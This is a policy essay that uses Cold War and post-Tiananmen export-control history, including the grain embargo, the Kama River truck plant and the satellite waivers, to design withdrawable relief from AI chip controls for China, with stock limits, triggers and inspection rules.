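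*Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the American share of the West's trade with the Soviet bloc had grown about twelvefold since 1969, though it never exceeded 15%. Most American exports to the Soviet Union were farm products. The last column of the table shows all other exports, which include ordinary industrial goods as well as advanced technology.

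| US exports to the Soviet Union | Total | Farm products | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $2.25 billion | $1.69 billion | $562 million |
| 1979 | $3.60 billion | $2.85 billion | $749 million |
| 1980 | $1.51 billion | $1.05 billion | $463 million |
| 1981 | $2.34 billion | $1.67 billion | $674 million |
| 1982 | $2.59 billion | $1.86 billion | $734 million |

Non-farm exports fell by 38% in 1980 but had nearly recovered by 1982, before allowing for inflation.

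### What Carter stopped

Carter had already used trade as a punishment in 1978. After Soviet courts sentenced several dissidents, he cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand computer to the news agency Tass and began requiring licences for oil technology, Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reported.

Carter's response to the invasion of Afghanistan went much further. In early January 1980 the Commerce Department suspended every outstanding licence for controlled exports to the Soviet Union and stopped processing new applications. On 11 January it denied eight applications for high-technology exports, as he told Congress.

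The department then reviewed the suspended licences. Exporters had returned more than 1,000 of them, but the suspension came too late for many. Officials cancelled over 500 without a review because the licences had expired or the goods had already shipped. Of those they reviewed, they reinstated 281 (more than half), revoked 120, cancelled another 54 and stopped processing 21.

New applications fared worse. Under guidelines adopted that spring, the United States stopped asking COCOM to grant exceptions for the Soviet Union, apart from a few humanitarian and security cases, and persuaded the other members to do the same. It also set stricter limits on computers. In the eighteen months to September 1981, it denied every application to sell high technology to the Soviet Union.

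The administration cut off computer parts for the Kama River truck plant and blocked Ingersoll-Rand from delivering another engine line. American officials had known since 1977 that the Soviet armed forces were using the plant's products, but did not know the scale until late 1979. Even then, the commerce secretary held that Moscow had broken no rules, because the original licences did not restrict how it could use the trucks. Washington had no agreed breach to act on and restored controls only after the invasion of Afghanistan.

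While the government was planning its response, an internal State Department list of suggested measures included restricting licences more than the allies did, but only if this would not put American companies at a disadvantage.

### The grain embargo

On 7 January 1980, President Carter ordered an end to farm exports to the Soviet Union (Carter, 1980, *Memorandums From the President on Shipments of Agricultural Commodities*). He exempted the 8 million tonnes of wheat and corn a year that a 1975 agreement guaranteed. The United States had offered up to 25 million tonnes for the year ending September 1980, so the order withheld as much as 17 million.

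Canada, Australia and the European Economic Community promised not to replace the missing grain, but took this to mean keeping their own sales at normal levels. Argentina refused to take part. The US Department of Agriculture expected the embargo to deny the Soviet Union 11 million tonnes by the end of June and other suppliers to replace only 2 million of that. Soviet imports still reached a record 31 million tonnes, 3 to 6 million less than Moscow had probably intended to buy.

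The grain shortfall was roughly 9% to 16% of expected imports, measured the same way as the effect of a chip ban. Unlike that effect, the shortfall shrank over time. The Soviet Union replaced about half the embargoed grain in the first half of 1980 and virtually all of it in the second. It also bought a record 700,000 tonnes of meat, so consumption per person did not fall.

American farmers lost much of their best foreign market. The United States supplied 74% of the Soviet Union's imported wheat and coarse grains in 1978–79, but only 24% two years later. Price supports for farmers cost the government slightly more than $2 billion. President Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, lifted it on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Congress then made another embargo harder to impose by requiring compensation for farmers if a president singled out their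 exports and by protecting existing contracts for up to 270 days.

The embargo on phosphates, which the Soviet Union used to make fertiliser, did no serious damage to the 1981 harvest because Soviet buyers found substitutes. It should have been easier to enforce, because the United States made 90% of the world's superphosphoric acid, the concentrated form that Moscow wanted. But the buyers replaced about half of the missing supply with raw phosphate rock from Morocco and Mexico, which was harder to process but good enough, and another 5% with acid from a Belgian company.

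### Kama River under the embargo

The truck plant managed in much the same way. The CIA found that parts for the foundry's IBM computer were readily available from Western Europe. The Soviet Union bought a complete engine line from Fiat in place of the Ingersoll-Rand one. When an American company refused to sell spare parts for the foundry's blasting machines, European firms supplied them. Managers also took parts from several unused imported computers to repair the others.

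The CIA estimated that the plant built about 75,000 trucks in 1981 and 105,000 in 1984. This was still well short of the planned 150,000, but the CIA blamed the shortfall on construction delays, supply shortages and poorly trained workers. Deliveries to the Soviet armed forces began to rise steeply in 1982, the year after the United States extended the embargo to all new equipment and spare parts for the plant.

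The CIA concluded that the embargo disrupted the plant in the short term and delayed some production. The Reagan administration told Congress that blocking the Ingersoll-Rand line had greatly delayed the expansion of engine production. Ingersoll-Rand lost an $8 million contract and then gave up another $60 million of business in the Soviet Union and East Germany because insurers would no longer cover the political risk.

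Other Western companies took over larger projects. For example, France's Creusot-Loire won a contract for a Soviet steel plant that the American firm Armco had expected to build with a Japanese partner. OTA noted that many observers accused Europe and Japan of "business as usual", even though their governments had promised not to take commercial advantage of the American restrictions.

### The pipeline dispute

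The allies began to disagree openly over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. West Germany, France and Italy wanted the gas so they could rely less on Middle Eastern oil, and their companies wanted the equipment orders. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban also covered European turbines with American rotors and blades.

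On 22 June 1982 President Reagan extended the US ban on oil and gas equipment exports to the Soviet Union to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies, even for contracts already signed. The French and British governments ordered their companies to deliver anyway. On 26 August Dresser France, an American-owned company, shipped three compressors. The US government cut off Dresser France's access to American goods and technology, and took similar action against Creusot-Loire and firms in Britain, Italy and West Germany.

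Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, after the allies agreed to study credit, energy purchases and strategic exports. Gas began to reach Western Europe through the pipeline in 1984. The American measures may have delayed the pipeline, but OTA thought their effect was hard to separate from the usual delays in large Soviet projects.

Europeans also complained that Reagan had freed American farmers to sell grain while asking European manufacturers to give up their own Soviet orders. The Netherlands could make a similar complaint if Washington restricted ASML but kept licensing Nvidia's chips. The MATCH Act also claims authority over foreign products that contain American technology, the same claim that provoked the revolt of 1982.

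Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, suffered lasting losses. It once sold 85% of the pipelaying machines that the Soviet Union imported, and its Japanese rival Komatsu sold 15%. After the licensing rules of 1978 and the ban of 1981, Caterpillar said the shares had reversed. Komatsu added capacity to meet the demand, and in March 1983 it announced a Soviet order for 500 machines worth $210 million.

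Controls could also lapse without any Soviet concession. According to a document in the Reagan Library, the administration was letting some of them expire even though Soviet human rights violations had not lessened. COCOM's limits on petroleum equipment with military uses stayed in place.

### How well the controls worked

OTA called the results of the grain and energy embargoes "inconclusive at best". It thought the embargoes had probably hurt the Soviet Union, but not enough to make a real economic difference. In its view, trade pressure works only when a country has a virtual monopoly or can persuade the other suppliers to join in.

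It was more favourable about controls on military technology. Allies listened when American officials could show that Soviet forces were using a particular product, and resisted when Washington wanted to weaken the Soviet economy in general. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno similarly argued in *Economic Containment* (1992) that the United States had weakened COCOM in the 1970s by seeking many exceptions for its own companies, and that the committee recovered in the mid-1980s once Washington concentrated on strategic technology.

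The National Academies' 1987 study, *Balancing the National Interest*, estimated that national-security export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, mostly through lost sales to other Western countries. It favoured controls shared with allies and recommended that the United States drop most of those it applied alone.

Licensing could not stop spying or smuggling. The CIA's deputy director testified in 1982 that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily useful Western technology covered by a CIA study. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) described a massive campaign that still brought Moscow thousands of pieces of equipment a year. Starting in 1982, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally supplied the Soviet Union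 with milling machines and controllers that helped its navy make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987.

### Whether the sales could be undone

Critics of détente often said that its technology sales could not be undone, and this was true of the goods themselves. An embargo could not recover grinders already shipped from Vermont or trucks that had already left the factory. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found few Western technologies that the Soviet Union could not eventually have produced itself, so the sales mainly saved it time. At the Kama River truck plant, they saved at least five years, and controls imposed after the plant opened could not reverse that gain.

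But the plant still depended partly on the West. In 1985 the CIA expected it to keep buying foreign spare parts and to need regular visits from Western engineers. A shared embargo could have done more damage than the American one did, because the plant survived mainly by switching to European and Japanese suppliers. The damage would still have been gradual, because Soviet engineers could make some of the equipment and by then were fitting out the plant's second phase almost entirely with Soviet machines.

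The supply of newer technology gave the West more lasting leverage. Kama River's Western equipment was highly advanced for the early 1970s, but it included no true robots or computer-controlled manufacturing centres. To keep up, the Soviet Union had to import, steal or copy each new generation. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* argued that engineers who only studied imported equipment might be poorly prepared to develop it further. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller similarly argues that the policy of copying American chip designs left the Soviet chip industry permanently behind.

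### How AI chips differ

The market for advanced accelerators is far more concentrated than the markets for grain, pipelayers or truck-engine lines were. If Nvidia and AMD stopped selling to China, it would have to rely mainly on Huawei, whose chips might be, like the Moroccan phosphate rock, an inferior substitute that is good enough for many purposes. Chipmaking equipment is closer to the Soviet case because several leading suppliers are outside the US, in the Netherlands and Japan.

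Chips become obsolete much faster than trucks. Eight years after it opened, the Kama River plant was building more trucks than ever, and newer models had not made its 1976 trucks much less useful. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, a dollar spent on accelerators would buy about 24 times as much computing power after eight years. Denying China new generations of chips would therefore set it back much further than export controls set back the Soviet truck industry.

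Kama River's workers damaged or neglected much of the equipment they received, and most of the plant's 86 imported riveting machines were unusable within two years. Chinese laboratories are much better at using what they buy, as DeepSeek showed with its H800s, so Washington could not count on poor management to limit the value of the chips China kept.

The first assembly line at the Kama River truck plant took about five years to reach full capacity, so Western governments had time to change their minds before the Soviet Union got the full benefit. Accelerators can be in use within weeks, so governments that export them to China would not have that time.

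## The opening to China in the 1980s and the controls after Tiananmen

In April 1980, three months after President Carter cut off most technology sales to the Soviet Union, his administration made it easier to sell similar goods to China. The Reagan administration loosened the controls much further. In June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people while clearing protesters from central Beijing. President George H. W. Bush stopped arms sales within two days but let most trade in civilian technology continue.

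### A decade of easing

American export rules sorted countries into lettered groups, and since 1972 China had been in the same group as the Soviet Union's allies. On 25 April 1980 the Commerce Department gave China its own group, with looser limits on dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses), according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997). In 1981 the Reagan administration decided to let China buy technology at about twice the level it allowed the Soviet Union. In November 1983 it moved China into a group with Britain, France and India. China was the only country in that group whose purchases still needed a national-security review and, in many cases, the consent of COCOM, the allied export-control committee.

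The reviews were slow, so officials defined a "green zone" of less advanced goods that the Commerce Department could approve alone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) reports that the zone grew from seven product categories to 27. From late 1985, COCOM's members could also approve green-zone sales to China without consulting each other. The United States sent COCOM 237 cases involving China in January 1986 and only 64 that August.

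The value of approved licences rose from $374 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, then fell to $3.4 billion in 1986. Computers made up most of the value. Applications rose from 4,300 in 1983 to 10,200 in 1985, when officials denied fewer than 1%. The licences approved in 1985 were worth more than total US sales to China that year, which were $3.9 billion. Approvals could exceed sales because several companies might obtain licences while competing for the same sale, and some buyers gave up or ran short of foreign currency. Approvals for H200 chips in 2026 also far exceeded deliveries.

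The United States also allowed arms sales to China, first by companies in 1981 and then between the two governments in 1984. The trade stayed small, with American companies delivering about $28 million of military goods to China from 1981 to 1985, compared with about $500 million to Taiwan.

The largest arms deal was Peace Pearl, a plan to fit 55 Chinese F-8 fighters with American radar, navigation equipment and other electronics for $550 million. The Reagan administration notified Congress of it in April 1986. The only earlier deal between the two governments was worth $98 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Agrees to Sell China Electronics to Update Jets*.

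### How the Soviet threat shaped judgements of risk

The main strategic purpose of the opening was to strengthen China against the Soviet Union, which kept large forces along the Chinese border. American officials therefore accepted risks they would not have accepted with Moscow. The rules after 1983 allowed licences even when the buyer was the Chinese military, and even if the goods might help China's military development. They reserved longer reviews or refusals for areas such as nuclear weapons, anti-submarine warfare and intelligence gathering.

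The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1987 that this policy posed at most a moderate direct risk to the United States. It thought China would be too weak to pose a serious threat for several decades, and that better Chinese defences would worry the Soviet Union more than the United States. It also noted that China struggled to use advanced technology. For example, Britain had transferred the technology for its Spey jet engine, but the Chinese factory had never succeeded in making the engine.

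These judgements depended on conditions that later changed. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing in May 1989 to repair relations, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. China built its own version of the Spey in the early 2000s. A joint AI project could create the same problem if officials judged chip sales by China's value as a partner at the time, because the chips and know-how could outlast the partnership.

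The 1989 controls had one small precedent. In October 1987 Washington suspended further easing of technology controls on China because China had sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. China could still buy everything the rules already allowed. Washington ended the freeze in March 1988, saying it was satisfied that China was not selling the missiles to Iran. The pressure may have helped, but the freeze was so brief and mild that it is weak evidence of how one would work in a more serious dispute.

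### Bush's measures and the end of Peace Pearl

On 5 June 1989 Bush suspended all arms sales to China and military exchanges with it. On 20 June he suspended high-level official visits and said the United States would seek to postpone new loans from the World Bank and other development banks. The killings were public, so nobody had to prove they had happened, and Bush already had the legal powers he needed.

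The exceptions began almost at once. On 7 July the State Department allowed the sale of four Boeing 757 airliners whose navigation systems China could have converted to military use. That same month Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing. In December Bush approved three licences for satellites that Chinese rockets would launch, worth about $300 million to American companies.

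Peace Pearl continued in part. The administration told about 40 Chinese officers working on the project in the United States to stay away, but let them return that autumn. The Department of Defense's *Update on China FMS Suspension* (1989) shows that in August the Pentagon approved a mission to persuade China to make a payment to keep its suspended arms programmes from lapsing.

China itself then withdrew from the project, telling the Pentagon in April 1990. The decision became public in May. The Los Angeles Times' *China Cancels U.S. Deal for Modernizing F-8 Jet* (1990) cites people in the defence industry who said China was worried about rising costs, which could have added $200 million to the price. Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that the State Department said it had made no deliveries. The two unfinished aircraft in the United States went back to China, according to The War Zone.

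The suspension was fully effective against the fighter upgrades because the equipment was still in development four years after the deal was announced. A suspension of chip sales would rarely stop so much of an order. But in December 1992 the State Department made an exception even to the arms suspension, releasing military goods that China had paid for before the killings, including electronics for the F-8, two radars and four torpedoes.

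### Section 902

The U.S. Congress wrote most of the measures into law in section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act, which Bush signed on 16 February 1990, eight months after the killings.

| What section 902 suspended | Special terms | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for arms and other military goods | Exempted parts designed for civilian products, unless the buyer was the army or police | Still in force |
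| Satellites for launch on Chinese rockets | None | Presidents waived it repeatedly until 1998 |
| Crime-control equipment | None | Still in force in 1997 |
| Nuclear cooperation | To lift it, the president also had to certify that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons | Cooperation began in 1998 |
| Further easing of COCOM controls | The president had to oppose higher performance limits for only six months | COCOM shortened its control list in 1991 |
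| Government investment insurance and trade-development funding | None | Still in force in 1997 |

The president could end any of these suspensions by reporting to Congress that China had made progress on political reform, for example by releasing political prisoners and lifting martial law, or simply that ending the suspension was "in the national interest". Congress did not have to approve either finding.

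The law also required a report on the sanctions and their effects within sixty days, by mid-April, but Bush did not send it until 16 May (Bush 1990).

Section 902 left China in its newer export group and kept the green zone. A neighbouring provision advised the president to consult COCOM about China's existing privileges, but only if repression deepened. Chinese buyers could therefore still obtain most of the civilian technology that the United States had allowed before June 1989.

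### Satellite waivers and the reaction of 1998

Kan (2003), in *China*, counted 13 presidential waivers covering 20 satellite projects between December 1989 and February 1998. Bush issued three and President Bill Clinton ten. Many of the satellites belonged to foreign companies that only wanted to launch them on a Chinese rocket. But China was the listed user for six of the projects, and Clinton approved five of those from 1996 onwards.

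In 1993 and 1994 aerospace executives, including Michael Armstrong, the head of the satellite maker Hughes, lobbied for the waivers and more exports, and against separate sanctions over Chinese missile sales. Clinton approved another satellite project in July 1994 while those sanctions were still in force. In 1996 he moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports.

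The United States twice waived missile sanctions on China in return for promises, restoring China's access to American technology. In 1991 it accused Chinese companies of sending technology for the M-11 missile to Pakistan, and it restricted exports of satellites and fast computers to China. It waived the sanctions in March 1992, after China promised in writing to follow international limits on missile exports. It made a similar accusation in August 1993, imposed sanctions again, and waived them in November 1994 after another promise. The promises did not remove any missiles already in Pakistan, and in 1996 new intelligence reports indicated that Pakistan had working M-11s.

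The satellite trade also gave China know-how. After Chinese rockets failed in 1995 and 1996, destroying satellites made by Hughes and Loral, engineers from the two companies reviewed the accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, a House committee found that the companies had passed on technical information without the required licences and made Chinese rockets more reliable. Loral denied telling China how to fix its rocket and said Chinese engineers had traced the fault, a bad solder joint, on their own. The commander of American forces in the Pacific thought any help had improved China's missiles only slightly. Loral later agreed to a civil settlement of $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing agreed to one of $32 million.

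Chip sales would carry a similar risk. A licence might cover only the accelerators, but the supplier's engineers could teach a Chinese laboratory a great deal while helping it find out why a large cluster kept failing.

News reports about Loral and Hughes in 1998 led Congress to tighten the rules. It returned satellite licensing to the State Department from 15 March 1999 and required a detailed justification for each waiver, covering 13 national-security and economic questions. Kan reported in October 2003 that no president had issued a satellite waiver since February 1998, and that China had made no commercial satellite launches since 2000. The stricter procedure does not fully explain this, because new missile sanctions had also blocked satellite exports since September 2001.

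### Faster computers

Controls on computers loosened despite Tiananmen. COCOM removed many less advanced goods from its list in September 1991, a year after the president's duty to oppose higher limits expired. In late 1992 the Bush administration considered selling China a Cray supercomputer, over objections from the Defense Department and the government's arms-control agency. The government eventually licensed the sale.

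In December 1993 the Commerce Department let companies sell China computers of up to 67 million theoretical operations per second without an individual licence. COCOM disbanded in March 1994. By early 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in China was 7 billion, about a hundred times higher. Computers were improving so quickly that a fixed limit would soon have covered common office machines, and manufacturers had commercial reasons to want it raised. A limit on accelerators would face the same pressure.

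### What China kept and where it turned

China kept the American equipment it had received before June 1989, including 24 Sikorsky helicopters, a civilian version of the Black Hawk. Chinese forces flew them for decades, although section 902 banned sales of helicopter parts. In 2013 China first flew the Z-20, which closely resembles the Black Hawk. The navy used General Electric turbines in a destroyer that entered service in 1994, then used Ukrainian turbines in later ships.

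China also found new suppliers. SIPRI's *China's Arms Acquisitions from Abroad* covers Soviet and Russian arms sales, which resumed in 1990, and purchases from Israel. Russia delivered the first Su-27 fighters in 1992, about two years after China left Peace Pearl. They were much more modern than the F-8s that the United States had agreed to upgrade. Israel had sold China arms in the 1980s and continued after 1989. It cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system under American pressure in 2000, eleven years after the ban began.

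European governments imposed an arms embargo in June 1989, but it was not legally binding, and some reportedly continued to allow defence-related exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1998, Congress's auditors found that even the limited American and European deliveries since 1989 could help China's armed forces, according to Aviation Week's *GAO*.

Some replacements took much longer. Military Periscope's *JF-17 Thunder multirole fighter* recounts that China began developing the FC-1 after a planned upgrade to another Chinese fighter, the J-7, was cancelled in 1990. The FC-1 did not fly until 2003. China would be in a similar position if it lost access to advanced accelerators, because no other country could offer it a substitute as Russia did with the Su-27.

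### Freezing relief and withdrawing it

In 1989 Washington withdrew the relief from export controls that it had given to arms sales to China. American arms companies had sold China very little apart from Peace Pearl. Licences for civilian technology were worth billions of dollars a year, and there the government kept the existing relief and only tried to stop the limits from rising further.

The response had other causes besides business interests. Bush wanted to condemn the killings without ending relations with Beijing, and an arms ban was a natural response to an attack by the army. A president who believed that China was secretly building superintelligence would have a much stronger reason to stop exports of civilian technology as well. The case is therefore better evidence of how Washington responds to conduct it finds shocking than of how it would respond to a direct threat.

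A freeze is easier to agree on because no company loses a sale it is already allowed to make. Allies are also more likely to accept one. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1987 that if COCOM stopped reviewing sales to China, it might be hard to persuade its members to start again.

For chips, a freeze would mean continuing to sell China the models it could already buy but nothing newer. It would have no effect on the first day. If the old models kept their price, then at Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, a dollar spent on them would buy about 33% less computing power than a dollar spent on new chips after one year, and 55% less after two. But China's stock of chips would keep growing. A freeze might suit a minor breach of a joint project's rules, but it would be a poor response to a secret training run.

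### Waivers in a statutory snapback

Presidents issued all 13 satellite waivers on national interest grounds, so they never had to show that China had met the conditions on political reform. Each waiver also covered only one or a few projects, which made it easier to defend than ending the ban altogether.

Waivers could likewise weaken a law that automatically restored chip controls. Six waivers for 150,000 accelerators each, the number BIS approved for Tencent in early 2026, would release 900,000 chips, slightly more than all the approvals of that period. These waivers would also be harder to undo than the satellite waivers, because the accelerators would stay in Chinese data centres, whereas foreign companies' satellites went into orbit and China kept the launch fees and some experience.

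Removing the waiver would make the law harder to pass, since presidents dislike giving up that discretion. Congress would also have to pass a new act before the government could reward China for returning to compliance. Clinton signed the 1998 law, which kept the president's power to waive the satellite ban but made each use of it slower and harder to justify.

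## Arranging relief so that it can be withdrawn

The 1989 suspension worked best against the F-8 fighter upgrade because American companies had not yet delivered the equipment. Relief from chip controls would also be easier to withdraw if China's partners kept control of as much as possible once China began to benefit.

### Which relief is easiest to take back

The table runs from the easiest form of relief to withdraw to the hardest.

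| Form of relief | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|
| Rented computing power | A foreign company owns the chips and can cut off the customer the same day |
| Licensed chips | They stop when their licences run out, unless China breaks the lock |
| Ordinary chips | They keep running, but fall behind newer models within a few years |
| Servicing of installed tools | Suppliers can stop it quickly, but China keeps the chips it helped to make |
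| New tools | A working factory can add to China's stock of chips for decades |
| Know-how | Engineers cannot unlearn it |

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China already gets around chip controls through the cloud, and it counts dependence on foreign computing power among China's weaknesses. Letting Chinese companies legally rent computing power abroad would preserve that dependence. But ending the rentals would not recover a model that a Chinese company had already trained on the rented machines and copied to China.

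The middle of the order is open to dispute. If the speed of a cut-off matters most, servicing belongs near the top, because suppliers can end it without recovering anything. If the contest is too short for a new factory to start production, new tools belong above ordinary chips. If Chinese engineers are likely to break the locks on licensed chips quickly, those chips should be treated as ordinary ones.

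### Setting a stock limit

For ordinary chips, the partners could limit how many China holds. Suppose they want reimposed controls to cost China at least a fraction *b* of its expected computing power after *T* years. Rearranging the formula for the bite gives the largest stock China can have when the controls return:

largest stock = *T* × [*m*(1 − *b*)/*b* − *h*]

In the base example, China imports 2 million H100-equivalents a year (*m*) and makes 1 million (*h*). For the bite to be at least 30% after one year, the stock can be no more than about 3.7 million. This limit falls as Chinese factories produce more.

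| Chinese output a year | Largest stock for a 30% bite after 6 months | Largest stock for a 30% bite after 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.8 million | 3.7 million |
| 2 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 million |
| 3 million | 0.8 million | 1.7 million |
| 4 million | 0.3 million | 0.7 million |
| 5 million | None | None |

At 5 million a year, China would lose less than 30% even if it had no stock. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei in 2030 is well above 5 million. The partners would therefore have to recalculate the limit every year. Relief on chipmaking tools would also use up that limit, because China could make more chips itself.

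Cutting imports would not help them stay within the limit, because China would have fewer future deliveries to lose and the limit would fall. It would fall to 1.3 million if China imported only 1 million a year, and rise to 8.3 million if China imported 4 million. To keep the bite at 30% in the base example, imports would have to grow from 2 million in the first year to 3.3 million in the second and 5.1 million in the third. World supply is growing faster than that, so suppliers could probably manage it, but China's stock would triple in two years.

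A limit based only on the bite would therefore allow a very large stock. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, explains why that is dangerous. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 while governments hold back AI software. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would run about 25 times faster, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how computing power affects research. One that would have taken a year could finish in two weeks, well before a ban on new chips had any effect.

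Davidson leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first and letting software improve slowly. That would keep everyone's stock of chips down, but it would also end chip imports, so no one could threaten to cut them off. A project that still sold chips would need an absolute ceiling as well as the 30% rule.

Rented and licensed chips ease the problem because China would lose them when it left. In the base example, China could hold up to 3.7 million ordinary H100-equivalents without reducing the bite below 30%. Each million it rented or licensed would raise that limit by 2.3 million, so renting 1 million would raise it to 6 million.

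### What should trigger reimposition

The partners would have to agree in advance which events end the relief and who confirms them. The time limits here are illustrative.

| Event | Who certifies it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | Nobody, since the notice is enough | Same day |
| Refused inspection | The inspectors whom China turned away | 3 days |
| Undeclared data centre or missing chips | A technical panel | 30 days |
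| Forbidden training run | A technical panel | 30 days |

A refused inspection is probably the most useful trigger, because inspectors can establish that they were refused without knowing what is inside the building. The rules would have to define carefully what counts as an inspection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that site visits are effective but costly, while remote video tours are cheaper but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage. The project could use video for routine checks and treat only a refused site visit as a violation.

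An undeclared data centre is harder to prove. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips from the factory onwards to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings. If they are right, a shortfall in the chip count should be the trigger for reimposing controls. But in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unsure where some of its chips are. A fair agreement would give owners time to declare smuggled chips without penalty and ignore small discrepancies. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, a forgotten room with 20 H100s would be a violation, but it would hardly justify ending all sales.

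In the base example, each month of deliveries after a violation lowers the one-year stock limit by about 560,000. If deliveries continue for six months, the limit falls from 3.7 million to about 330,000, far less than China already has. Suppliers should therefore pause deliveries as soon as a member makes a formal accusation with evidence. They could hold the chips in the United States, where the January rule already requires laboratories to test samples from every shipment.

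**Notice.** Treaties often require a country to announce its withdrawal in advance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. If chip deliveries continued during that time and Chinese companies doubled their orders, they would receive 1 million more chips. If China were at the stock limit, this would reduce the first-year effect of the reimposed controls from 30% to 15%. China should therefore have to keep meeting its obligations, such as admitting inspectors, throughout the notice period, but deliveries should stop on the first day. China could still stockpile chips before giving notice, so the agreement would also need a monthly cap on deliveries.

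Relief should lapse unless the partners renew it, so that it ends if they cannot agree on whether China broke the rules. With renewal every three months, the average wait between a violation and the next renewal decision would be about six weeks. No single agency should make that decision, since BIS alone postponed the return of its suspended Affiliates Rule. Requiring two of the three main supplier governments to approve each renewal would make it harder for Washington to overlook a violation for commercial reasons.

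A panel of experts could find a violation but have no power to act on it. Friedman criticizes Plan A on this point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that outside evaluators can make up for a government's lack of knowledge but cannot supply legal authority or a way to settle disputes. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would therefore each have to write the panel's findings into their own licensing rules before China joined.

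### What existing proposals provide

The main proposals say more about how to detect defection than about how to withdraw what the defector has received.

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause and no rule for chips already delivered. Decisions about enforcement, or about whether a non-member is in good standing, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them, for a total of 67%. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need all the other founders, or support from other members, to act against China, and a Dutch refusal could be enough to stop it. Companies' shares carry no votes, so the founders' margin over two-thirds might be wider.

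In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that provides for export controls, economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous AI projects. It would also allow challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites) and support each government's own intelligence gathering. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The council could act effectively against a third country, but it might struggle to act when one of the two governments accused the other. American export controls would then depend on the US government's own judgement of the evidence.

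The Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's proposed treaty on certified AI regulation, links chip access to compliance most directly. An international AI agency would check each country's safeguards, and a country that failed would lose access to chips but could regain it by complying again. The proposal follows the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states without international safeguards.

Belfield argues that a cut-off would work because advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since new generations make them outdated within years or even months. This argument is good for a race at the frontier but weaker for a secret project that needs only a fixed amount of computing power. Belfield also expects the agency to start with American allies but not China, which could later earn access to chips by proving that it complied.

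Plan A has the most detailed arrangements for cheating and collapse. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through sales records. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan aims to finish its AI safety work within that time.

The ten-year window applies only while the declared chips remain under audit. If China left openly, it could use those chips too. Plan A therefore gives each country the means to stop the other's new data centres. 80,000 Hours reports two methods, which Kokotajlo would combine. Each side's chips would need regular codes from the other side, a form of offline licensing. Each side would also build its new data centres in a country its rival could easily reach, which might be Canada for China and Mongolia for America.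 If the deal collapsed, the rival would move to seize the data centres, and the owner would presumably destroy its own chips first.

Each country would keep about as much computing power as it had before the deal. Davidson doubts that the rest of the arrangement would work in time. A defector could copy its new models elsewhere before losing its data centres, and the other country would have to sacrifice its own data centres to punish it. China would also keep the research methods that American companies had published under the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, partly shares this concern. He thinks building up data centres makes sense only if the monitoring and the threat of destruction are both reliable, and if secret projects are dangerous enough to justify moving quickly.

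### Protecting China from arbitrary reimposition

China, by contrast, would worry that Washington would use these powers when China had done nothing wrong. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai already warns that the American side may want to monitor how buyers use licensed chips throughout the chips' lifetime. Forethought's voting rule would do little to reassure Beijing, since Washington could use its 52% to block any enforcement against the United States, while China could not buy enough shares to protect itself without help.

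No treaty could physically stop an American president from using American export law. Safeguards can only give the president more to lose by using it and deprive the president of other countries' support for doing so.

A neutral panel might decide whether China had broken the agreement. The United States and China could each appoint two members and jointly choose three from other countries. A finding would need five of the seven votes, so neither country could condemn or clear China on its own. If the panel cleared China and Washington reimposed controls anyway, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have good grounds to let their companies keep supplying and servicing chipmaking tools in China. They could do much less to maintain China's supply of accelerators, which come mainly from American companies.

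Accusations could become a way to delay deliveries. In the base example, a 30-day pause would hold back about 160,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement could limit the number of pauses each year and require suppliers to release the chips if the panel missed its deadline.

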